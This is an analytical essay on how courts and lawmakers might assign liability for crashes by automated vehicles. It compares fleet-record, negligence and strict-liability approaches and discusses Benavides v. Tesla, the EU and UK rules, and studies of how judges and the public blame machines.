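| Total | 10 | 10 |

A driver whose parked van was hit by a car from fleet A could show that fleet B's software usually avoids parked vans. A cyclist hit by a car from fleet B could show that fleet A's software usually avoids cyclists. If both claims succeed, each design is defective by comparison with the other, although the two fleets are equally safe overall and five times safer than human drivers. Any system will be worse than some rival at something, so a court that compares systems one accident at a time can nearly always find a defect.

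Comparing totals avoids this but leads to a problem that Wagner raises himself. Once human drivers are no longer the benchmark, the natural comparison is with other algorithms. If the standard is the best algorithm on the market, every other manufacturer is selling a defective product. Suppose three companies' fleets have 10, 12 and 15 crashes over the same distance. The second and third companies would pay for all their crashes, and the first for none. If the second company then released an update that cut its total to nine, the first company's cars would become defective even though they hadn't changed.

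Chance makes this worse. If two equally safe fleets each had an expected 64 crashes, the number in the Insurance Institute's study, their actual totals would typically differ by about nine. A best-algorithm rule would make the unlucky company pay for every crash. It would also discourage new companies, which start with less data than the leader and would be liable for every crash until they caught up.

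A court could soften the rule by requiring a fleet's record to be only reasonably close to those of the leaders. It could also limit the second company's liability to its excess, two crashes in 12. Because nobody can tell which two crashes were the extra ones, the company would pay each victim a sixth of their losses. It would then pay for the right amount of harm, but every victim would be badly undercompensated.

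Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, a French law professor, questioned in 2019 whether courts could apply the consumer-expectation test to artificial intelligence at all. Miriam Buiten and colleagues (2023) agree that performance is usually the relevant criterion, but point out that it is not always clear which results should count as defects. They would also divide responsibility according to control, making producers responsible for development and testing, and users responsible for monitoring systems that still need it. That division suits a Level 2 car better than a robotaxi, whose passenger has nothing to monitor. The robotaxi company would bear nearly all of the responsibility, but this does not settle how safe its system has to be.

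### The alternative to a set of weights

American courts that use the risk-utility test usually expect the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design. For a heater that starts fires when it tips over, the alternative is a cut-off switch. A driving network's design consists largely of its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusted, and nobody can identify which of them should have been different.

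An alternative also has to be better overall. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law that adopts the risk-utility test, explains that preventing the claimant's injury is not enough if the alternative would have introduced other dangers of equal or greater magnitude. This condition matters a great deal for learned systems, because retraining removes some errors and introduces others.

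An earlier version is a real alternative because the company built, tested and used it. If a Waymo had injured a child while passing a stopped school bus in October 2025, the family could have pointed to the software used before the August release, which introduced the fault. But the old software may have been worse at other things. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, going back from the larger network to the old one would have prevented 489 mistakes per 10,000 pictures, including the one a claimant cared about, but brought back 928 others.

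The family would do better to propose the August release with one more test beforehand. A test that replayed encounters with stopped school buses might have caught the fault, and the company could then have delayed or corrected the release. This alternative keeps the improvements and costs relatively little. It also shifts the dispute toward how the company checked its software, which a court can examine without understanding the weights.

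**A later version** shows what the company could eventually do, but not that it could have done so before the crash, since the fix may depend on data from the crash. American federal courts do not let a claimant use a later repair to prove a defect, although they may admit it to show that a repair was feasible if the company disputes that. A repair may also fail. Waymo updated its software for construction zones in June 2026, but its cars drove into closed freeway lanes again that autumn, so a claimant who had relied on the update as the safer alternative would have had to explain why it failed.

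The date of the crash matters too. If it happened before the first known school-bus failure in September 2025, Waymo could say that it did not know of the problem. If it happened in early November, when the company had decided on a correction but not finished installing it, the claimant could argue that the alternative was to update the cars faster or keep them away from school buses until the update was ready.

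**A rival's model**, taken whole, is the weakest of these candidates. Its weights depend on the rival's cameras, sensors and training data, so another company cannot simply put them in its cars, and the rival will not hand them over for a trial. A rival's overall record can show that a better result was achievable, but using it raises the best-algorithm problem again. A separate feature of a rival's system is more useful. When NHTSA compared Tesla's Autopilot with other Level 2 systems, it focused on how well they kept drivers attentive, which a company can improve without adopting another company's network.

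Claimants may often have their best argument in features separate from the learned network. Jenifer Hanki, the cyclist who sued Waymo after a passenger opened a door into her path, can argue that the car should have stopped elsewhere or done more to warn its passenger, without proposing a different set of weights. The court can ask how many injuries such a feature would have prevented, what it would have cost and whether it would have caused other injuries. It can ask the same about a speed limit near schools, a ban on driving in freeway construction zones or a written rule that overrides the network.

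Lerch suggests that the law may treat the learned and hand-written parts differently. When safety depends on a rule that engineers have written, the law in practice requires the program to get it right. Lerch thinks the law may tolerate some inaccuracy when a manufacturer chooses machine learning, which only approximates the desired behaviour. This tolerance is reasonable for tasks nobody can write rules for, such as recognising a person in a strange costume, but applying it more widely would reward companies for training a network to do what a simple rule could do more reliably. Lerch asks whether the law might require explicit rules where a system has to guarantee a minimum level of safety. The risk-utility test could have that effect, because the written rule would be the feasible alternative.

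### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. Both directives make a manufacturer liable for a defective product without proof of negligence, but the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

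A product is defective under the new directive if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is objective and concerns what the public at large may expect. The claimant does not have to identify an alternative design. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, the safety rules that apply to it and any recall.

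The directive lists software as a product. Lerch, writing about the 2022 proposal, called this an eye-catching but "unspectacular novelty" because lawyers already widely accepted that software was a product. A court must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning after release affects it. The preamble adds that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. A company therefore gains little by arguing that it never programmed the dangerous action. Lerch notes that the 2022 proposal assumed that most systems do not change in the user's hands. Waymo's cars fit that assumption, because the company trains its software centrally and then sends it to the cars.

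The directive treats central updates separately. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its control. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software or updates that it still controls, or from its failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. But a product is not defective just because a better product or update exists or appears later, which resolves the simplest version of Wagner's problem. Courts will still have to distinguish updates that a car needed to be safe from those that merely improve it.

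The new rules on evidence help claimants more than the definition of defect does. Someone with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
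- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect is likely. The company can rebut each of these presumptions. The legal scholars Duffourc and Gerke criticised the 2022 proposal, arguing that claimants would still struggle when harm came purely from a system's opaque reasoning. The final rules have the same weakness when the machine's action was not obviously wrong and nobody can say what it should have done instead.

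None of these provisions creates a defence based on the fleet's overall record, but a good record can still be evidence. A manufacturer can argue that the public is entitled to expect a car that is much safer than human drivers, but not one that never crashes. Wagner expects courts to weigh costs and benefits in practice when they decide what safety people may expect, which would make the record relevant. However, courts applying the 1985 directive have sometimes found that people could reasonably expect more safety than a product statistically provided.

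The record should count for least where the directive presumes a defect. Suppose a robotaxi drives between cones into a closed lane and hits a worker. Evidence that the company's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would not show that this car was working properly, or that the public must accept cars that ignore cones. In the Santa Monica crash, a child ran out from behind a tall vehicle and the car braked hard. Nothing obviously malfunctioned, so in a crash like that the record would support the company's case that it had supplied a safe product.

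Evidence about a group of products can also count against a manufacturer. In a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice held that if devices in one production series had a potential defect, a court could treat every device in the series as defective without testing the one in the patient. The new directive's preamble keeps this possibility for products that people expect to be especially safe, such as life-sustaining medical devices. A fleet of cars running identical software resembles such a series, though no court appears to have extended the ruling to a fleet.

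### Thin data in the company's hands

The most practical objection to a fleet test is that the data may not exist when the manufacturer needs them. Pankey lists questions that current law leaves open, such as which road conditions a test should cover and how many miles on freeways and in cities are enough. The twofold threshold also requires more evidence than a simple comparison with human drivers. A fleet would have to drive about 550 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was at most half the American rate for 2013.

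Police-reported crashes are a more realistic measure. A fleet as safe as the one in the Insurance Institute's study would have to drive roughly 20 million miles for an 80% chance of showing that it is at least twice as safe as human drivers. That is about 400 times the distance California requires of cars in each phase of testing. Manufacturers would therefore have to rely mainly on simulation before sale, or collect most of their premarket data while already carrying paying passengers.

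If a system's design is its weights, every update creates a new design, which has no record on the day it is released. Courts could let a company rely on the previous version's record if the new version had passed demanding tests, but the company's protection from liability would then depend on those tests as much as on miles driven.

The company also controls most of the evidence. It decides where the cars drive, keeps the logs and often calculates the comparison with human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's injury rate is 90% below the human benchmark the company uses, which would make its cars ten times as safe as human drivers. The rate is 47% below the Insurance Institute's lower benchmark, which would make them just under twice as safe. The second comparison is deliberately harsh, but both benchmarks are defensible, and under a fixed threshold the choice between them could decide whether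 an injured person is paid.

In *The Road to Optimal Safety*, Fodouop (2023) argues that a regulator with direct access to the cars' data would control these risks better than lawsuits can. He notes that an automated car can record a terabyte of data in less than an hour, while NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order asked companies to describe each crash in a text box on a PDF form. Of the lawsuits he reviewed, some had settled, one had failed on technical grounds and others were still pending, so they had revealed little about why the cars crashed. He wants NHTSA to reconstruct each crash from the logs, rerun it in simulation and raise its safety standards when the results show cars could do better.

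A standard that rises after crashes uses the data better than a threshold fixed before sale. But it requires an agency with the staff and computing power to check what companies submit, and Fodouop says NHTSA had not begun to build that capacity. If the agency merely accepted the companies' simulations, the evidence would be as one-sided as before.

### Once the threshold is met

A fixed threshold also weakens the incentive to improve. Suppose a fleet has 40 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100, and a $1 million update would prevent ten of the 40. If each crash costs its victims $200,000, the update would prevent $2 million in losses. A company that had to pay for its crashes would install it, but one that has already passed Geistfeld's test would save nothing in damages for faulty design, because its design already counts as safe enough under the law.

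Waymo is well below such a threshold. Its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and half the human benchmark is about 1.89, so its rate could rise to 2.8 times its present level and still meet the threshold.

Geistfeld's proposal puts some pressure on companies to keep improving safety. A company with a safer fleet could advertise a lower premium, and the rule on updates would cover safety problems that appeared after sale. However, the premium creates pressure only if customers notice it, and people who walk or cycle near the cars cannot add to that pressure by refusing to buy. The update rule deals with known problems and gives a company little reason to spend money looking for unknown ones.

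Fodouop warns that weak rules could let safety level off below what companies could achieve, while overly strict rules could delay automated vehicles and leave more people to die in ordinary crashes. Geistfeld worried mainly about delay and called overly strict standards "self-defeating". Dawid and Muehlheusser (2022) support this concern with an economic model in which stricter liability can slow both the spread of automated vehicles and the overall improvement in their safety.

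*Liability for Robots* (Guerra et al., 2021) proposes that operators and victims be liable for accidents caused by their own negligence, and that the manufacturer be liable for accidents that nobody's negligence caused. The manufacturer would then pay less as its fleet's record improved, however good that record already was, so it would have a reason to invest in research that no court could order it to do.

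The usual objection is that this charges the manufacturer for the crashes its cars cause but gives it no credit for those they prevent, so the manufacturer may deploy too few cars. This objection weakens as the cars improve. If each injury crash cost $200,000, a manufacturer whose cars had Waymo's injury rate would owe about 13 cents a mile even if it paid for every crash, including those that were someone else's fault. At half the human benchmark rate, it would owe about 38 cents. A company with a record like Waymo's could therefore probably afford to do without Geistfeld's protection, which would most benefit a company that had only just passed his threshold.

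## Liability decided crash by crash

Whereas Geistfeld would judge a properly working car by its whole fleet's record, William Widen and Philip Koopman would judge only how the car drove in the crash at issue. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they ask legislatures to create a legal category called the "computer driver". After a crash, a court would compare the car's driving with that of an attentive, unimpaired person in similar circumstances. If the car drove worse and that caused the injury, its manufacturer would owe damages for negligence, as a careless driver would.

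### How a computer driver would be liable

Koopman and Widen imagine a car whose maker invites the owner to take a nap. While the owner sleeps, the car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk, and the police arrest the owner. If a person had been driving, the civil case would be easy. In American law, a driver who breaks a traffic law without an excuse has automatically breached the duty of care, a rule known as negligence per se. Under the computer-driver category, the same rule would apply to the car, and the manufacturer would pay the damages.

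Koopman and Widen consider ordinary negligence quicker and cheaper than product liability for everyday collisions, though they would keep both available. In a negligence claim, the victim's family would not have to find a fault in the network's weights or propose a better design.

Jenifer Hanki's complaint about the Waymo door already reasons in a similar way when it compares the car with human taxi drivers.

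Existing rules on shared fault would carry over. Suppose a robotaxi turns left in front of a speeding car, the speeding driver loses $100,000, and a court puts 40% of the blame on the robotaxi. In a state with pure comparative fault, the manufacturer owes that driver $40,000. In states that bar claims by anyone at least half to blame, it owes nothing. A few states still bar a claimant who was even slightly at fault.

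Some cars hand control back to a person. Koopman and Widen (2023), in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, propose a period during the handover in which the person cannot be contributorily negligent. This would prevent a company from escaping liability by returning control moments before impact.

### One act or a policy for millions of trips

Koopman and Widen argue that past good conduct does not count in deciding guilt under tort or criminal law. Someone who saves 1,000 lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". Forty years of perfect driving do not excuse a drunk driver who runs a red light, although a good history may reduce the penalty. In their view, a computer driver that halves road deaths should likewise not be excused for negligent driving in a particular case, unless lawmakers override tort law.

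Comparing a manufacturer to a person who saves 1,000 people and later kills one is imperfect, because the person made separate choices and could have saved the 1,000 without killing the one. A manufacturer's single choice of which software to release governs millions of trips, and the same setting in that software can save some people and kill others.

For example, suppose a car passes a million vehicles parked beside the road for every one it is about to hit. Automatic braking software that misreads one in 10,000 of them as a threat will brake hard for no reason 100 times for each crash it prevents. If 2% of those stops cause a rear-end collision, the software causes two crashes for each one it prevents, so the company sensibly leaves the feature off. One of its cars then hits a parked vehicle that any attentive person would have avoided, and the company is negligent under the computer-driver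 standard.

Making the company pay for the crash is less unfair than it looks, because the owner of the parked vehicle gets paid and the company can still keep a setting that was wise. Human drivers are in a similar position. Every driver's attention lapses now and then, and courts still make drivers or their insurers pay when a lapse hurts somebody.

Punishment is different, because a jury that punishes a company for a setting that saves lives on balance pushes it towards a more dangerous setting. Koopman and Widen's argument is therefore most convincing when the benefit could have been achieved without the harm, as with a car that runs red lights, since running them saves nobody.

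### Abbott's conditional rule

Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, would give the overall record a limited role. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), he observes that courts apply negligence law to injuries caused by people but strict product liability when a computer causes the same injuries. He thinks this makes businesses prefer human workers even where machines would be safer.

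Under his proposal, a supplier would first have to prove that its machine is probably safer on average than a person. If it succeeded, courts would judge each accident under negligence, looking at what the machine did rather than how engineers designed it. If it failed, strict liability would still apply.

Abbott imagines self-driving cars that avoid collisions better than people do overall but are worse at avoiding white cars. The negligence rule would still apply after a crash with a white car, but the supplier might well lose, since a reasonable person would probably have seen the car. He says the same of software that reads scans better than doctors overall but does worse than they do on lung cancer.

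A supplier could also lose the rule's protection. In Abbott's example, Tesla predicts one death per 200 million miles, but claimants show that the real figure is one per 50 million, so strict liability applies again. He rejects a version that would protect a company as long as it honestly believed its prediction, partly because the company would then have less reason to monitor its cars. A new fleet has driven too few miles to prove much about its death rate, so it would probably start under strict liability. That is a reasonable default, because the company rather than the victim then pays for the harm while the fleet's safety is uncertain.

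His case for leniency rests on getting safe machines into use quickly. Suppose a human driver causes one death per 100 million miles and a computer causes one per billion. If each drives ten billion miles, together they cause 110 deaths. Making the computer ten times safer would reduce the total to 101, while replacing the human with a second copy of the original computer would reduce it to 20.

The arithmetic is right, but it supports leniency only if strict liability seriously delays adoption. A cost of about 13 cents a mile is unlikely to keep a fleet like Waymo's off the road.

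Abbott presents negligence as relief for manufacturers, while Koopman and Widen present it as help for victims, because they compare it with different rules. Negligence is easier on manufacturers than a rule that makes them pay for every crash. But American "strict" product liability still requires proof of a defect, which for a learned system often means a costly argument about alternative designs. A claimant who only has to show that the car drove badly is better off than one who has to make that argument. Abbott's rule could therefore raise what some manufacturers pay.

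Abbott would also hold human drivers to the computer's standard once computers are safer and practical to use. A person who still chose to drive would then pay for any crash that a computer would have avoided. Courts have long refused to excuse defendants for lacking ordinary abilities. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, the court held a man of allegedly low intelligence to the standard of ordinary prudence.

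### If the manufacturer pays for every crash

Fault is hard to apply to systems whose behaviour surprises their makers. In *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021) give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. Its designers may never have considered people who sleep on floor mats. Smart and his colleagues would look for fault in how well developers tested a system and explained its limits to buyers, but they also find the arguments for strict liability compelling.

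They quote four of those arguments from David Vladeck, an American law professor:

- People injured through no fault of their own deserve compensation.
- Manufacturers can absorb the cost or spread it through their prices.
- Nobody has to pay for litigation over fault that no one can establish.
- A predictable rule may encourage innovation better than a "quixotic search" for fault.

If a manufacturer pays the full cost of every crash its cars cause, the total it pays equals the total harm. Courts can therefore consider one crash at a time and still give the company an incentive to improve its overall record.

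The earlier example shows the difference. Human drivers had 100 crashes and the machine had 20, 15 of which an attentive person would have avoided. We assume here that each crash costs $200,000, that careless driving caused all 95 of the human crashes the machine prevents, and that none of the machine's crashes counts as a malfunction.

| Who bears the cost, in $ millions | Drivers and their insurers | Manufacturer | Victims | Total |
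|---|---|---|---|---|
| People drive | 19 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Machine drives, human-driver test | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Machine drives, fleet-record test | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Machine drives, strict liability | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Abbott's rule gives the same result as the human-driver test here, because this machine is clearly safer than people.

The rules also reward different improvements. Suppose an update prevents four of the five shared crashes but causes one new crash that an attentive person would have avoided, so crashes fall from 20 to 17. Under strict liability, the manufacturer saves $600,000. Under the human-driver test, it pays $200,000 more because it owes damages for 16 crashes instead of 15. Under the fleet-record test, it owes nothing with or without the update. A different update might prevent two crashes that an attentive person would have avoided but cause three that such a person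 would not have avoided. That update would make the cars more dangerous, yet it would save the manufacturer $400,000 under the human-driver test.

Economic analysis of law explains part of this gap. A 1947 American judgment about a runaway barge gave negligence a formula, under which a person should take a precaution if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

To apply it, a court has to estimate all three quantities. Under strict liability, the court only has to measure the harm. The company makes the comparison itself, since it holds the logs and knows what a fix would cost.

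The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care has no reason to consider the remaining harm when deciding how many miles to drive, because it doesn't pay for that harm. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm caused by each additional mile. But fully compensated victims have less financial reason to be careful, so strict rules usually reduce damages when the victim was at fault.

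Strict liability still leaves some disputes about conduct. A drunk driver who hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light has caused that crash, and no sensible rule would hold the robotaxi's maker liable. The case is harder when a robotaxi brakes suddenly for no reason and is hit from behind, because a court would have to decide whether the robotaxi or the driver behind it caused the collision.

For victims, the choice of rule matters most in crashes that nobody could easily have avoided. Waymo estimates that an attentive driver would have hit the girl in Santa Monica harder. If that is right, her family would probably recover nothing under the computer-driver standard. Strict liability would cover her losses, though her compensation might be reduced because she ran into the road.

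### How prevented crashes earn credit

Under strict liability, manufacturers receive nothing directly for the 95 crashes they prevent, but the people who would have paid for those crashes save money. In the example, careless drivers and their insurers owed $19 million. A taxi company that replaced its drivers with the machine would save that $19 million and pay $4 million, either directly or through the price of the cars. A private buyer would pay less for insurance, and the manufacturer could charge more for a car that came with the cheaper policy.

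The credit is incomplete when drivers do not pay for all the harm they cause. Many carry little insurance, and some victims never claim. Switching to the machine lowers the total liability bill only if

relative risk < share of human crash costs that drivers and insurers now pay

If that share were 40%, human drivers would owe $8 million, still twice the $4 million owed by the machine's manufacturer. But the manufacturer of a machine with a relative risk of 0.5 would owe $10 million, so strict liability could discourage a product that halves injuries. This is the best economic argument for protecting manufacturers, and it applies to machines only moderately safer than people. A robotaxi ride that replaces a train journey rightly earns almost no credit.

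### Britain's insurer-first rule

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 imposes something close to strict liability, with the insurer paying first. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the people injured, including the insured person. The injured people do not have to prove negligence or a defect. The insurer can pay less if the victim was partly to blame. It can also limit its liability to a policyholder who altered the software against the policy's terms or failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

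The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. By then the victim has been paid, and the technical dispute is between companies that can afford experts. But the insurer still needs a legal ground for its claim. If it must prove a defect and cannot, it bears the cost itself. The manufacturer is then affected only indirectly, through higher premiums for that model, though these do follow the model's overall record.

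The Act covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as self-driving, so British courts will have little opportunity to apply the rule until the full authorisation scheme starts.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict concerns a Level 2 car, which a person was supposed to be driving. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Electrek reports that the car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

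Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal crash, in which the driver had been drinking. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, *Benavides* was the first such case with a third-party victim. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads (geofencing), monitored drivers better, and made the car brake for the Tahoe. Before the trial, Fortune (2025) reported their claim that the car had detected the Tahoe but had not warned McGee.

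In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee alone caused the crash, because his foot on the accelerator overrode the cruise control and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla said that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 but only one, a Cadillac, restricted where it worked, and that no car on sale could have prevented the crash. It also said that the software that detected the Tahoe was collecting data for future features and could not control the brakes.

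In August 2025 the jury put the victims' losses at $129 million and found Tesla 33% responsible, which made its share $42.57 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the case as pending.

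Much of the dispute is about what McGee would have done in another car. Tesla says he would have reached for his phone anyway, but Robertson (2024) argues in *Litigating Partial Autonomy* that partial automation leads people to rely on the system too much and slows their reactions when it fails. She had predicted that courts would make manufacturers share liability in such cases. A driver who has to steer every second may well leave a dropped phone on the floor, so the jury's division of blame is plausible, although no fleet statistic could establish what McGee would have done.

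The compensation works much like the strict-liability calculation, with Tesla paying for its share of the harm, but the punitive damages bring its total to 5.7 times that share. Paying several times the harm can make economic sense if most victims never recover anything. If only about one in six did, sixfold payments to those victims would roughly equal the harm to all of them. But Florida's test for punitive damages concerns how badly the company behaved rather than how many victims go unpaid.

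Florida law also limits punitive damages in such cases to three times the compensation. Tesla argues that this means three times its own share, which would set the limit at $127.7 million. If the limit is instead based on the victims' full losses, it is $387 million and the award stands. Tesla also relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to let another family seek punitive damages over Autopilot because the features met industry standards. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

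Tesla warns that the verdict will discourage companies from introducing safety features. This is a reasonable objection, to some extent, to the punitive damages, which could far exceed the harm a feature causes. It is a weak objection to the compensation, because a feature may not be worth introducing if it doesn't earn enough to cover its share of the harm.

Many cases end without a ruling that other cases can use. In September 2026, Tesla settled another suit over an Autopilot death (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026). *Benavides* raised the question of how a computer should drive, but Hanki's suit against Waymo raises it more directly because nobody in the car was supervising the computer.

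### Other crashes as evidence

American courts are wary of evidence about a product's other accidents, because jurors may take a long list as proof of a defect. The party offering such evidence generally has to show that those accidents were substantially similar to the one in the case.

The *Benavides* plaintiffs wanted to introduce a collection of 229 incidents. Judge Bloom excluded it because the incidents had too little detail to show similarity, and she admitted only three named crashes, according to a case summary by Midpage (2025), a legal research service. A week later, she admitted 211 NHTSA accident reports for the narrower purpose of showing that Tesla knew of a possible danger, as Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) describes. She applied a looser test of similarity for this purpose and told the jurors not to infer from the earlier accidents that the car was defective.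 Tesla argues that the Eleventh Circuit has never approved a looser test.

The distinction makes sense because a count of 211 crashes can show that the company had reason to look into inattentive drivers, but without mileage it cannot show that the system is dangerous, since the fleet may just be very large. But jurors may find it hard to use the reports for one purpose and ignore them for the other, particularly when the plaintiffs' lawyers cite the same crashes as a reason to punish the company.

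Federal law also bars the NTSB's board reports, which contain its conclusions about cause, from being used as evidence in civil suits. Its investigators' factual reports are admissible. If the Santa Monica crash led to a federal trial, jurors could see the investigators' measurements but not the board's view of why the car hit the girl.

Evidence from the car is usually better than either, but the company holds it. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs' side recovered data that helped reconstruct the last moments before the crash. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla said it had failed to provide the data earlier by mistake.

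### What a crash rate can prove

Federal courts admit evidence if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less likely, unless the risk of misleading or prejudicing the jury substantially outweighs its value. They generally do not let drivers use a clean record to prove that they drove carefully on a particular day. That rule was written for people, but if a legislature made software a legal driver, it would be odd to let the manufacturer use the software's clean record in a way that a human defendant could not use their own.

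A fleet's record could help a court when nobody knows what happened. For example, a robotaxi and a cyclist might collide at a junction where one of them must have run a red light. If cyclists there run the light once in 1,000 crossings and the company's cars once in 100,000, the odds are 100 to 1 that the cyclist ran it, before any other evidence. But robotaxis record their surroundings, so a court will rarely need such odds. If video shows that the car ran the light, the fleet's record doesn't make that act careful.

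Statistics matter more in a dispute about design, because an alternative design has to be safer overall. Tesla argued that braking for objects outside the lane would cause needless stops and new collisions, and that the plaintiffs had never shown that geofencing would improve overall safety. It defended the design by citing these side effects and industry practice, not Autopilot's average crash rate.

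That average would have been little help in deciding about geofencing. Goodall estimates that only about 7% of Autopilot miles were off the freeway, and a restriction to freeways would have affected only those miles. If their crash rate had been three times what his method implies for early 2021, Autopilot's overall rate would have risen only from 23.9 to about 30.2 crashes per 100 million miles. That is still 38% below the 48.8 that Tesla reported for driving with safety features alone. A court deciding about geofencing needs the crash rates with and without Autopilot on the roads in dispute.

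In Hanki's case, too, Waymo's low injury rate is weak evidence of whether its car should have stopped in a bike lane. Comparing Waymo with taxis on the number of cyclists hit by opening doors per 100,000 drop-offs would be much more useful for judging whether Waymo needed a better warning, and the result could help either side.

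## How jurors and the public respond to single machine failures

A court can admit the right crash rate and still reach a poor decision if the people hearing the case ignore or misread it. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied this with invented cases of crashes and missed diagnoses, changing one detail at a time, such as whether a person or a computer was driving. Most participants read a short text and heard no lawyers or witnesses, so these experiments are better evidence of first reactions than of what a jury would decide after a trial.

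### Losing trust in an algorithm that errs

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term algorithm aversion for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than a person does. In their five studies, participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Some first watched a statistical model make forecasts, some watched a person, and others watched both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's next forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it forecast better than the person.

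Later experiments narrowed the finding. Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people often follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm, but their participants had not seen the algorithm fail. In 2021 Benedikt Berger and colleagues found that people relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers, and that a difference appeared only after they saw the advisers err. Showing that an adviser could learn from its mistakes offset the loss of trust. A robotaxi company might therefore win back some trust by visibly correcting a fault, if the correction works.

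### The same crash with and without a driver

In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) tested 967 trial judges, nearly all American, at judicial conferences. The judges read about a taxi that hit a pedestrian after glare from a mirrored building fooled either the driver's eyes or the car's sensors. They also read that self-driving and human-driven cars had similar accident rates.

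In the first study, 531 judges divided the fault between the taxi and a pedestrian who was jaywalking and glancing at her phone. She would recover nothing if they assigned her more than half. In the second study, the taxi company had accepted full liability, and 436 other judges only had to decide how much to award the pedestrian for pain and suffering.

| | Human driver | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
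| Average share of fault given to the taxi | 43% | 52% |
| Judges who would let the pedestrian recover | 51% | 67% |
| Average award for pain and suffering | $256,000 | $330,000 |
| Median award | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Judges who awarded nothing | 21 | 9 |

The gap in fault is about 0.37 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect, but it moved one judge in six across the threshold that decided whether the pedestrian got any money. The evidence for a gap in damages is weaker because a few very large awards raised the averages and about a fifth of the judges gave no figure, although the difference remained in a statistical test that allowed for the skew.

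The comparison with a human driver also depended on the driver's name. Judges who read that the driver was named Brad gave the taxi 39% of the fault, compared with 43% for DeShawn and 47% for Bonnie. The difference between the result for Bonnie and the result for the driverless taxi was small enough to be due to chance.

Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that the judges were biased, but they concede that the first result has a reasonable explanation. If glare dazzles a robotaxi, its engineers may not have tested for glare, whereas a dazzled human driver has only had a momentary lapse. That explanation doesn't account for the difference in damages, because the company had already accepted liability and the pedestrian's injuries were the same in both cases.

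People sometimes blame the driver more than the machine. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* summarises experiments with almost 5,000 people in which a person and a car shared control. When both made a mistake, participants blamed the person more. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver even though they recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to take over. The jury in *Benavides* put two-thirds of the fault on the driver.

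One explanation is that blame depends on what people think each driver can do. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, found that participants blamed the human driver more in one scenario, so they did not hold machines to a higher standard in every case. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people made allowances for a difficult situation but still blamed the automated car more than a human driver. Together, these results suggest that people consider the facts of a crash but start from an expectation of what a machine should manage, and that expectation may be wrong.

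### Blame for a car that was not at fault

A company can face liability even when somebody else causes the crash. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, asked people about crashes in which the automated car was not at fault. Participants noticed most that the person inside had no control. They imagined that person driving, assumed the person would have avoided the crash, and concluded that the technology had prevented this. They therefore held the car's maker more liable than either the driver or the maker of an ordinary car in the same position. People who distrusted automated cars were more likely to reason this way.

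The participants were in effect using a reference driver who reacts instantly and can brake without limit. In the Santa Monica crash, a juror who imagines a driver stopping in time will think the car did badly, even if Waymo is right that an attentive person would have hit the girl harder. A defined model of the reference driver at least lets the two sides argue about its assumptions.

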